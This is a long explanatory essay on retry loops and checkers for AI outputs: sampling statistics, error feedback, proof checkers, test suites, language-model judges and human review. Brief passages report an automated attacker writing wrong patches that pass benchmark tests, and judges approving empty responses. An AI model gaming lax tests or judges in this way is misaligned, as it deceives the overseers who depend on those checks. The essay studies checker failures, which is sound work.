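| 3 | 13% | 43% | 36% |
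| 5 | 3% | 39% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% | 34% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 18% | 34% |

After five attempts, 39% of the problems remain unsolved, whereas a calculation from the average success rate would give 3%. Reaching 3% takes about 54 attempts. The easy half is practically finished after two attempts, so later attempts go almost entirely to the problems with a 5% success rate.

The last column adds an imperfect checker to the two-group set. The checker accepts every correct answer (β = 1) and a tenth of the wrong ones (α = 0.1). Answers accepted on the first attempt are right 91% of the time, because most of them come from easy problems. A single rejection raises the chance that the problem is hard from 50% to 95%. By the fifth attempt, practically all the remaining problems are hard, and on those the checker accepts almost two wrong answers for every right one.

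On any single problem, the correct share of returned answers, r, does not depend on the number of attempts. Over a set of problems, the share falls as more attempts are allowed, because the additional attempts go mostly to problems with a low r. In this example, it is 91% with one attempt, 77% with up to five, and 68% with up to twenty. An answer accepted late is therefore more likely to be wrong, and a system that records how many attempts each answer took can send the late ones to a stricter check. Network engineers don't need to do this, because the false acceptance rate of a CRC is so small that a packet that gets through on the tenth try is about as trustworthy as one that gets through on the first.

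### Why the last problems take so long

Real problem sets have more than two levels of difficulty. The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how success rates vary across problems. In it, the share of problems with a success rate near p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The average success rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between retries of the same problem is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). When a is small, many problems have success rates close to zero.

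Among the problems that are still unsolved after k failures, the average success rate is a/(a + b + k). It falls with every round because the easier problems drop out. Each round leaves a share (b + k)/(a + b + k) of the remaining problems unsolved, so after n attempts the unsolved share is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

In the network formula, every factor in such a product would be 1 − s, and the unsolved share would fall exponentially. Here the factors rise towards 1. Each equals 1 − a/(a + b + k), so the logarithm of the product falls roughly in line with a × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows only as fast as a × ln n. The unsolved share therefore falls in proportion to n^(−a), a power of the number of attempts. Bay and Yearick derive the same law and give its constant, Γ(a + b)/Γ(b), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial.

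With a = b = 1/2, the average success rate is 50% and ρ is 0.5. A quarter of the problems remain unsolved after 5 attempts, 5.6% after 100 and 1.8% after 1,000. Halving the unsolved share takes about four times as many attempts, or 2^(1/a) times as many for other values of a. If every problem had a success rate of 50%, each further attempt would halve the unsolved share. If the model can never solve some problems, coverage levels off below 100%.

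### What repeated sampling achieved

Much of the evidence on coverage comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from models of that time, on mathematics, programming and formal proofs. Coverage rose with the number of samples over nearly the whole range. On SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model resolved more issues than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost less than a third as much.

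Yet these gains are far smaller than the average success rates suggest. With s at 15.9%, the network formula predicts that 30 attempts resolve over 99% of the issues, but 250 attempts left 44% unresolved. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems per attempt. The formula predicts coverage of 86% after 10,000 attempts, but Brown and colleagues measured 7.1%. The Pythia models, which the researchers suspect had seen less code in training, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts.

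Bay and Yearick calculated ρ from the same data. For two Llama 3 models on two sets of mathematics problems, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61. On the harder set, MATH, the 8-billion-parameter model had an average success rate of 27% and a ρ of 0.48. A Beta distribution with those values predicts coverage of 79% after 100 attempts and 94% after 10,000. Brown and colleagues measured 82.9% and 98.4%. The Beta predictions are somewhat low, but they are much closer than that of the network formula, which predicts that fewer than one problem in a trillion would remain unsolved after 100 attempts.

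Bay and Yearick also calculate that, for estimating a model's average accuracy on a benchmark, n attempts at each problem are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. At the values they measured, 10,000 attempts per problem are equivalent to about two, so the way to improve the estimate is to add problems. This limit doesn't apply to retries meant to get a correct answer to a given problem. Each attempt still improves the chance of getting one, as long as the success rate on that problem is above zero.

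Newer models show even stronger correlation. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode to 16 models, five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. If every problem had a success rate of 50%, that would happen on about 6% of them. Among the 14 models with comparable settings, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. Part of this correlation comes from the low temperature of 0.3; repeated sampling usually uses 0.6 to 1.0. Zhou and colleagues warn that their values are specific to this benchmark and temperature. They also did not check whether providers reuse stored answers, which would make retries truly dependent.

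A long run of failures still does not prove that a problem is out of reach. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Fresh runs of 128 attempts solved about 19.5% of them. If a model solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing throughout the first run and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the second, so the collection was bound to contain some solvable problems.

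If the unsolved share follows a power law with exponent −a, each doubling of the number of attempts multiplies it by 2^(−a). A drop of 19.5% between 128 and 256 attempts gives an a of about 0.31. At that rate, solving half of the 1,000 problems would take about nine times the original number of attempts, or nearly 1,200 per problem. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of an attempt and the other possible uses of the money.

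### Voting without a checker

Coverage helps a user only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Without a checker, a common substitute is to sample many answers and return the most frequent one. As the number of samples grows, each answer's frequency approaches the model's probability of giving it, so the vote converges on the model's most likely answer.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. As the number of samples grows, coverage (the chance that at least one sample is correct) approaches 100%, while the chance that a vote among the samples picks the correct answer approaches zero. If the model's errors are instead spread over dozens of wrong answers, each given a few percent of the time, 30% is enough for the correct answer to win the vote. Voting over many samples works only if the correct answer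 is the model's most common one, and taking more samples doesn't change which answer that is.

With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 256 samples contained a correct answer for 88% of the 500 problems, but voting got only 45% right, and it had nearly reached that level after 64 samples. The correct answer had an outright majority on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the successful votes came from problems on which the model was usually wrong but its errors were scattered. Brown and colleagues had seen the same plateau with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. They chose answers by voting or with *reward models*, which are models trained to score answers, and going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised accuracy at most from 40.50% to 41.41%.

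### Failures that pass and failures that stay

A retry helps only if the cause of the failure can go away between attempts. A *transient* failure comes from chance in a single attempt, such as a slip in arithmetic or a poor first step that the rest of the answer builds on. A *persistent* failure comes from something that all attempts share. The prompt may leave out a fact that the answer depends on, or the model may misread an ambiguous instruction the same way nearly every time, or lack a skill that the task requires.

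Radio engineers dealt with this distinction long before language models. Errors on radio channels come in noisy spells, and *Automatic repeat request on fading channels* (Beirouti, 1992) studies how the length of these spells affects ARQ. Two of the channels in this thesis are noisy a quarter of the time, but a noisy spell lasts about 3,300 bits on average in one and about 330,000 in the other. With such long spells, a packet that fails will probably meet the same conditions if the sender repeats it immediately. Beirouti found that ARQ delivers less data when fading is slower. The remedy was to repeat the packet on a different frequency, where the channel may be good.

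Faulty equipment also concentrates errors. *Corrupt data over TCP* (2016), an engineer's account of a fault at Twitter, reports that on most days no machine in the fleet saw a packet with a bad TCP checksum, but one faulty switch corrupted about 10% of the packets that passed through it. The usual assumption that corruption is evenly spread was therefore wrong, and a fleet-wide average would have described neither kind of route well. A packet sent through the bad switch still had about a 90% chance of arriving intact, so a few tries were nearly always enough. But on the 1,000 problems that Labiad and colleagues collected, the average success rate per attempt was 0.23%. Retransmission copes with uneven errors as long as even the worst routes are fairly reliable, and language models are often unreliable on their hardest problems.

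Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, argued that retrying a failed software operation usually works, even though the same program with the same input might be expected to fail the same way. Gray called a fault that recurs on every retry a "Bohrbug" and one that disappears when someone tries to look at it a "Heisenbug". Reviews, testing and months of use remove most Bohrbugs. The remaining faults depend on rare circumstances, such as a full memory or two processes colliding, and these have usually changed by the time the operation runs again. Gray compared this explicitly with checksums and retransmission in communications.

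Gray tested the idea on the error logs of several dozen systems. Each ran a spooler, the program that manages print jobs, as a set of processes that stopped as soon as they detected a fault. A partner process then took over and retried the operation. If the partner also failed, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. One of 132 software faults was a Bohrbug, according to the result quoted in *Background on "fail fast"* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University.

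That is as good a record as retries have anywhere, but it depends on the years of testing before the measurement, which had already removed the failures that retries could not fix. A user who gives a language model a new task has no such history to rely on. If the model has performed a task correctly many times, a sudden failure is more likely to be transient, so a plain retry is sensible. On an unfamiliar task, a first failure is more likely to come from the task itself.

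### Returning the error message

In the two-group example, an unchanged attempt succeeds 50% of the time at first, 9.5% of the time after one failure and 5% after two. After enough failures, a changed attempt is a better use of the budget, even if its chance of success is modest. The most common change is to show the model its failed output and the error message and ask for a correction.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested this with a design borrowed from drug trials. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, worked on 378 short programming tasks. After a failure, each model got up to eight retries under one of four conditions. In the first, it received only the original prompt again. In the other three, it also received its failed program, along with either a bare notice that the program was wrong, the real test output, or the test output and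 a request to diagnose the fault in words before rewriting.

| Model size | First attempt | Original prompt only | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Returning the test output to the smallest model appears to gain 12.2 points over the first attempt alone, but it does 6.1 points worse than the same number of plain retries. The test output also had no measurable advantage over the bare notice at any model size, so the improvement came from the extra attempts. For the largest model, the differences between the conditions were not significant, but the diagnosis used 2.5 times as many output tokens as plain retries.

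Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to edit it. Between 33% and 68% of retries that included the failed program were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of plain retries. Showing the model solutions to other tasks did no detectable harm, so prompt length does not explain the loss. Retries that include the failed program are dependent even on a single problem, because the earlier attempt is part of the input. The loss was larger for models with worse first attempts. It also appeared in a second model family, where a DeepSeek model that solved only 20% of the tasks at first lost 13.8 points.

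Stronger models seem to make better use of the error message. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on two sets of short programming tasks, with up to four rounds of repair. Every model improved, and the first two rounds produced 76% to 95% of the gain. The models repaired about 77% of the failures caused by an undefined name, which the error message identifies, but only about 45% of those where the program ran and gave a wrong result.

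For four of the models, Arimbur also compared repair with five independent samples. Llama 3.1 8B solved more problems with fresh samples (79.9%) than with repair (76.8%). Repair did better for Llama 4 Scout and for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%). Qwen3 32B solved the same share either way. Repair used fewer tokens for all four models, and less than half as many for the 70B model. But repair's lead for the 70B model is only four problems out of 164. Arimbur also acknowledges that the two methods ran at different temperatures, zero for repair and 0.8 for the fresh samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repair.

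The two experiments are compatible. An error message helps if it contains something the model did not know and the failed attempt is worth building on, and both are more likely with a capable model. In Arimbur's small trial on 50 harder problems, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none at first, partly because the problems required programs to read input and print output in a set format. With error messages, it solved eight.

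There is less evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that four models improved when they received error messages on 32 problems that models often failed, and that DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved most consistently. But it measures the gain against a single attempt, and Verma's experiment shows how misleading that comparison can be.

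### Rewording the prompt or adding a hint

Sampling settings can limit how much retries vary, so they are worth checking before changing the prompt. Labiad and colleagues re-examined a method in which one model generates helpful concepts and a second model uses them to answer. Its published advantage over plain sampling disappeared once plain sampling ran at temperature 1.0 and could draw from nearly all likely tokens. The original comparison had allowed only the most likely tokens that together made up half of the probability.

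They then tried several changes on the 1,000 problems that had shown no success in 128 attempts, always with 128 new attempts per problem:

| What the answering model received | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The original prompt | 19.0% |
| One of ten general hints, such as to work backwards from the result | 22.6% |
| Hints written for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Hints for this problem from an untrained 7-billion-parameter model | 28.9% |
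| Hints for this problem from the same small model after training | 39.2% |

Changing the wording alone thus added about four points, but on a second set of problems the general hints added nothing. Most of the gain came from hints that fitted the problem. The small model had learned to write these through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it when its hints led the larger model to correct answers. Labiad and colleagues checked whether the hints gave away the solutions and found the answer in only 0.44% of them.

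Varying the hints also helped. The system solved 22.7% of the problems when all 128 attempts followed a single hint, and 39.8% when the attempts were divided among ten hints. A bad hint makes all the attempts that share it fail together, so dividing them among several hints works like Beirouti's change of frequency.

On harder tasks, a model may be missing only one idea. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) gave four recent models 57 olympiad problems that required full proofs, with three runs per problem. When GPT-5.5 received a sketch of a working strategy, at most 25 words long, it completed a valid proof within the first 200,000 tokens in 162 of 171 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 113 runs with the same help, and in 153 when it could use eight times as many tokens. The right hint can therefore make a hard problem easy, but someone has to be able to supply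 it, and these sketches came from reference solutions that people had checked.

In the same experiment, GPT-5.5's success without a sketch grew with the token budget much as the formula for independent chances predicts, as if each further block of 200,000 tokens were a new attempt. The formula fitted Opus poorly, because Opus often needed more than one block to turn a good idea into a complete proof. For such a model, starting over can discard useful work, which never happens when a network resends a packet.

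Hasan and colleagues counted how many solved runs, out of 171, a fixed policy lost compared with making the better choice on each problem. For Opus, always restarting lost 3.1 and always continuing lost 2.2. For Muse Spark 1.2, always restarting lost 0.6 and always continuing lost 9.7. The difference for Opus is small for a sample of this size, but the difference for Muse Spark is large enough to suggest that developers should measure whether to continue or restart separately for each model.

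## What the checker compares with, and how often it is wrong

In a network, the sender computes the check value from the original data. The checker in an AI system has no correct version to compare with, because nobody would ask a model for a proof or program they already had. It instead compares the output with a *specification* of what a correct output must be like, such as a theorem to prove, a set of rules, a list of tests or a written instruction.

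A wrong output can get through if the checker misapplies the specification, or if it correctly applies a specification that differs from what the user wants. A better checker reduces only the first kind of error.

Answer keys come closest to a reference copy. They exist for many mathematics problems used to train and test models, but a checker can't compare answers with them bit by bit, because "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, cites an audit of four configurations of common answer-matching programs. These recognised between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. One program also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based matcher accepted no wrong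 answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. Keys exist only for problems that somebody has already solved, so a user with a new problem can't check the answer this way.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes a search, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Many other tasks are also harder to do than to check, such as writing a program that can be tested by running it, or finding a plan that can be checked by following it step by step. For these tasks, the checker can be much simpler than the generator and need not share its weaknesses.

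*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes this computational gap from a factual one, in which a model recognises a fact more reliably than it recalls one. Recalling the final score of a basketball game requires no search, and no quick calculation can confirm the answer. Without an outside source, a model checking the score can rely only on its memory, as the generator did.

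Recognition still helps somewhat. When asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right one 50% of the time. When shown a score and asked whether it was right, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. That makes β 0.80 and α 0.12, and at p = 50% the formula gives an r of 87%. However, the researchers invented the wrong scores, and a model may find its own mistakes more convincing.

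The advantage also disappears where the model knows least. Davidson and colleagues found that with too little training data on a subject, such as older lottery numbers, models can neither produce the facts nor recognise them. Models can also accept outdated facts. When the researchers trained models to replace one invented fact with another, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. In the tests on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, more reasoning did not improve checking overall. For facts, it is better to look the answer up. A league's record of results, for example, gives the checker a reference copy, so the loop works much as it does in a network, except where the record is wrong.

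### Proof checkers

The strongest checkers in use test formal proofs. The generator writes the proof in a language such as Lean, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model retry. For the formal statement, α is practically zero, so r is practically 100% however small p is.

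The length of the proof then hardly matters to the reader. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote in 11 days, working largely autonomously. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. According to Anthropic, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who began a community effort to formalise the theorem in 2024, said that Claude's proof assumes nothing but the axioms of mathematics. Instead of reading the 13 million lines, readers need to check only that the formal statement matches Fermat's claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n above 2.

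Few specifications are that short. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct used the model to verify a cryptographic argument. Most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of iterations. No proof checker can confirm that a formal statement matches the informal intention behind it, so a person has to. For a full cryptographic protocol, that may mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the cryptography paper by hand.

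*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof covers every possible input, including those a fuzz test never tries. During the work, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

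EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the theorems' limits. They apply to 239 entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They state that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This covers most of what matters to a user worried about attackers who exploit memory errors. But a library that decodes a photograph into the wrong colours can satisfy such a theorem, so a user who wants correct pictures still needs another check.

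Automatic translation into formal language is another source of error. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a model's answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, even though its proof checker makes almost no mistakes. Presumably it accepted most of the wrong answers because they were mistranslated.

Misstated problems are also more common among solved problems than in the original collection, because an omission in the statement often makes a problem easy. Suppose 5% of a set of formal statements are misstated, and a model proves 90% of those but only 1% of the faithful ones. Then only 17% of the accepted proofs answer the intended question. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of open problems written in Lean that includes simpler variants partly to catch such mistakes. A disproof of an easy special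 case may indicate that a definition is wrong. The risk of misstatement also depends on the field. *OEIS Open* (2026) rates it as relatively low for conjectures about integer sequences, which generally involve only integers and elementary operations.

### Rule-based validators

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues asked GPT-4 for plans in Blocksworld, a puzzle in which stacks of blocks must be rearranged into a given arrangement. They used a conventional program, a validator, to check each plan against the rules and the goal. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews the results. GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After the validator reported what was wrong with the others and GPT-4 revised them, 88 of the 100 plans were valid.

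The same study also had GPT-4 judge its own plans. GPT-4 rejected only one of the 55 valid plans but accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so β was 98% and α was 84%. Of the 92 plans it accepted, 59% were valid, compared with 55% before checking. Both loops used the same generator and puzzle, but only the loop with the validator was worth running.

A current model would probably judge these plans much better than GPT-4 did. However, the validator's advantage comes from Blocksworld having a complete set of rules, so any plan that satisfies them all is correct. Most tasks have only partial rules, so an output can satisfy them all and still be wrong.

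Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, studied such rules in network administration. Seven small language models proposed answers, simple programs of 28 to 49 lines tested the answers, and the system passed doubtful cases to the much larger GPT-5.5. Each program tested something that every correct answer must satisfy, so a failure proves that the answer is wrong. A pass proves much less:

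| Task | What the check tests | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding contradictions in network policies | Whether the request declares the same connection both allowed and forbidden | 0% |
| Translating a request into configuration rules | Whether every place and address occurs in the request, and the number of rules roughly fits | 5.6% |
| Turning log entries into general templates | Whether the template can reproduce the original entry | 14.4% to 30.0% |

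The third check is weak because a template can pass by being too general. A template with only a placeholder for any text would reproduce every log entry. The last column is 1 − r, which depends on the generator as well as the check, although Masood and Nofal call it a false-accept rate.

They also included multiple-choice questions about telecommunications but found no useful rule for them. All the options are well formed, so identifying the right one requires knowledge of the subject. The full system scored 78.2% on these questions, almost the same as the best small model alone (78.0%) and well below GPT-5.5 (84.2%).

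### Test suites

A wrong program can pass a test suite that leaves out the inputs on which it fails, as did programs that Stroebl and colleagues examined. Tests can also be stricter than the task requires.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the benchmark, which uses hidden tests to decide whether a model has resolved a real software issue. OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 tasks for review because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each selected task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the selected tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark).

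In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details specific to one solution. One task was to write a tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests imported a function called get_annotation. The description never mentions that name, so a model could solve the problem completely and still fail because it had named its function something else. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that was not in the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three because the original programmer had fixed all three together.

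A retry loop can't easily recover from this kind of false rejection. False rejections do little harm if the next correct output has a fair chance of passing, but these tests reject every correct output that doesn't happen to match the hidden detail. On such a task, β is close to zero, even if its average over the benchmark is high.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the project's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some original fixes or task descriptions from memory. In such cases, a pass may reflect the model's training data more than its ability to solve a new problem.

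OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Many of the flaws were again overly strict tests, but some tests were too lax and let incomplete fixes pass. An automated review with a final human judgment found such lax tests in 4.1% of the tasks, and a panel of engineers found them in 9.4%.

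Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker tried to write patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. An ordinary generator, which isn't looking for lax tests, would submit such a patch less often.

Even good tests leave out much of what a project needs. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other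 code, and some didn't fix the issue.

The newest model in that experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models, unlike human contributors, could not revise their patches after a review. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what models can do. The result does show how much r depends on the standard for a correct patch, since all of these patches passed the tests but about half met the maintainers' standard.

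FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, judges a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote, which cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's conventions. FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, keeps the maintainers' standard. The criteria are still a specification written in advance, but they were written by the people who would have to maintain the code.

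### Language models as judges

For an essay, a medical answer or a proof in ordinary prose, there may be no rules or tests to run, and the usual checker is another language model. Gupta and Joshi find that such judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while the rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers.

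One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one study but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In a retry loop, it is still much more useful than a judge that accepts a third of the wrong answers. These figures may overstate its accuracy, though, because the researchers produced the wrong answers artificially.

The following table shows r calculated from some of these measurements, assuming that α and β are the same on easy and hard problems.

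| Checker | α | β | r at p = 50% | r at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher with answer key, MATH-500 | 0% | 89.6% | 100% | 100% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 2.0% | 60.8% | 97% | 62% |
| GPT 5.4, scores of NBA games | 12% | 80% | 87% | 26% |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 83.8% | 71% | 12% |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld plans | 84% | 98% | 54% | 6% |

At p = 5%, none of the model-based checkers raises the share of accepted answers that are correct much above 60%. The assumption behind the last column is also optimistic, because error rates usually rise on harder material. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. As the generator improved, the share of wrong answers that the judge caught fell from 68% to 17%, so α rose from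 32% to 83%. A judge's average error rate on a benchmark can therefore be far from its error rate on the problems where the loop relies on it.

Written criteria narrow the judge's task but do not remove these errors. A weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the unmet criteria for medical answers and 19.8% for scientific ones, with a panel of leading models as the reference. Some judges can also pass answers that have no content. In one study, language-model judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. Across a set of such empty responses, the average acceptance rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. An ordinary generator rarely produces a lone colon, so this matters mainly when something pushes the generator towards outputs that the judge will accept.

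### What happened to 700 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia writes a mathematical proof in ordinary prose, checks it with a language-model verifier and revises it. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran it on the 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database then listed as open. The verifier passed answers to 212 of them (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

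Mathematicians then reviewed these answers. Twelve were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the remaining 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

| Standard | Correct answers among the 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's | 200 | 100% |
| Correct for some reading of the problem | 63 | 31.5% |
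| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier need not have been especially bad to pass 137 flawed proofs. A verifier with β/α of about 9 would give the same 31.5% on problems the generator solves 5% of the time. Open research problems have low success rates almost by definition, so most of the answers that even a fairly good verifier passes are wrong.

The other 50 failures had a different cause, and even a perfect proof checker would have accepted them. Feng and colleagues traced most of them to terms with more than one valid meaning. The database explained its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia, which often chose another meaning. In other cases, the website or Erdős's own writings had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. Running Aletheia again with the same text would probably have led to the same misreading.

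Formal proofs of Erdős problems depend on interpretation in the same way. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a Lean proof by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, and calls it the first recognised case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no earlier solution in the literature. But the database's statement of the problem was vague at the time, and it was unclear what Erdős had intended. Lean could confirm the proof of one precise version, but people had to decide whether that version was the right one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, warns against treating language-model screening, expert review and proof-kernel checking as evidence for the same claim.

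### People as checkers

People are often the last resort when automatic checks disagree or run out, but their error rates can be high. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove unfair ones. The later audit still found about 82 flawed tasks among the 500 they kept.

METR also measured how consistently maintainers judge. Along with the AI-written patches, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. If a merged patch counts as correct, the maintainers' β is 68%, lower than the language-model judge's on MATH-500. Some of the disagreement was over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to acceptable. They also worked without the automated tests they normally rely on.

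The checker's expertise also matters. Most of the mathematicians who first graded Aletheia's answers did not specialize in the relevant fields, and Feng and colleagues accepted less reliable judgments to save time. Specialists then examined the 27 most promising answers. At one point the team counted nine new solutions found autonomously, but they reduced the count to five after searching the literature further. Deciding whether a proof was valid turned out to be easier than finding out whether it had already been published and whether it answered the intended question.

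Reviewers' time limits human checking more than anything else. A computer checks a packet almost instantly, so a network can repeat a transmission any number of times. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, even a flawless reviewer has to read 20 attempts on average to find a correct one. Feng and colleagues used an AI verifier because their team could not have evaluated answers to all 700 problems.

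A person can notice that the specification is wrong, which none of the automatic checkers described so far does as part of its normal work. For example, the mathematicians who found misread Erdős problems planned to propose corrected statements, and the engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified questioned the tests as well as the programs.

### Who stands at the end point

Saltzer and colleagues considered a file transfer complete only when the checksum of the copy on the receiving disk matched the original's. The end point for AI output is whoever or whatever will use it, such as a maintainer who has to support a patch, a network that runs on a generated configuration, or a mathematician who asked a question. A check is end-to-end only if it tests whether the output serves that use.

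A format check tests only whether the next program can read the output, and a test suite tests only the behaviour its author thought of. A proof checker covers more, from the formal statement to the end of the proof, but it misses any error made before somebody wrote the statement. These are all per-hop checks unless the specification completely captures the user's need. Aletheia's 50 correct answers to the wrong questions resemble the packets that the M.I.T. gateway damaged in memory before computing valid checksums for them.

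*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the end-to-end argument to AI agents that delegate work to one another. In its example, one agent asks another to summarise the clauses of a contract that determine who must compensate whom. The reply is clear and well organised, but wrong about which party is liable. Ordinary retries handle crashes and timeouts because the calling agent can detect them, but a confident wrong answer looks like a right one until somebody tests the content.

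One of Mittal's remedies is to give an agent some tasks to which the caller already knows the answer. This supplies the missing reference copy for a sample of the work. A developer can measure a checker in the same way, by mixing outputs already known to be right or wrong into the checker's normal workload. The share of right outputs that it accepts estimates β, and the share of wrong outputs that it accepts estimates α. For these estimates to be accurate, the sample should contain the kinds of mistakes that the generator actually makes.

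Per-hop checks are still useful because, as Saltzer and colleagues argued, they reduce the work left for the final check. In the Erdős project, the AI verifier reduced 700 problems to 212 answers, the first human graders reduced those to 27, and the specialists accepted 13. The specialists could not have done their part without the earlier stages, but those stages mainly reduced how much they had to read. Confidence in the 13 accepted answers rests on the specialists' judgment.

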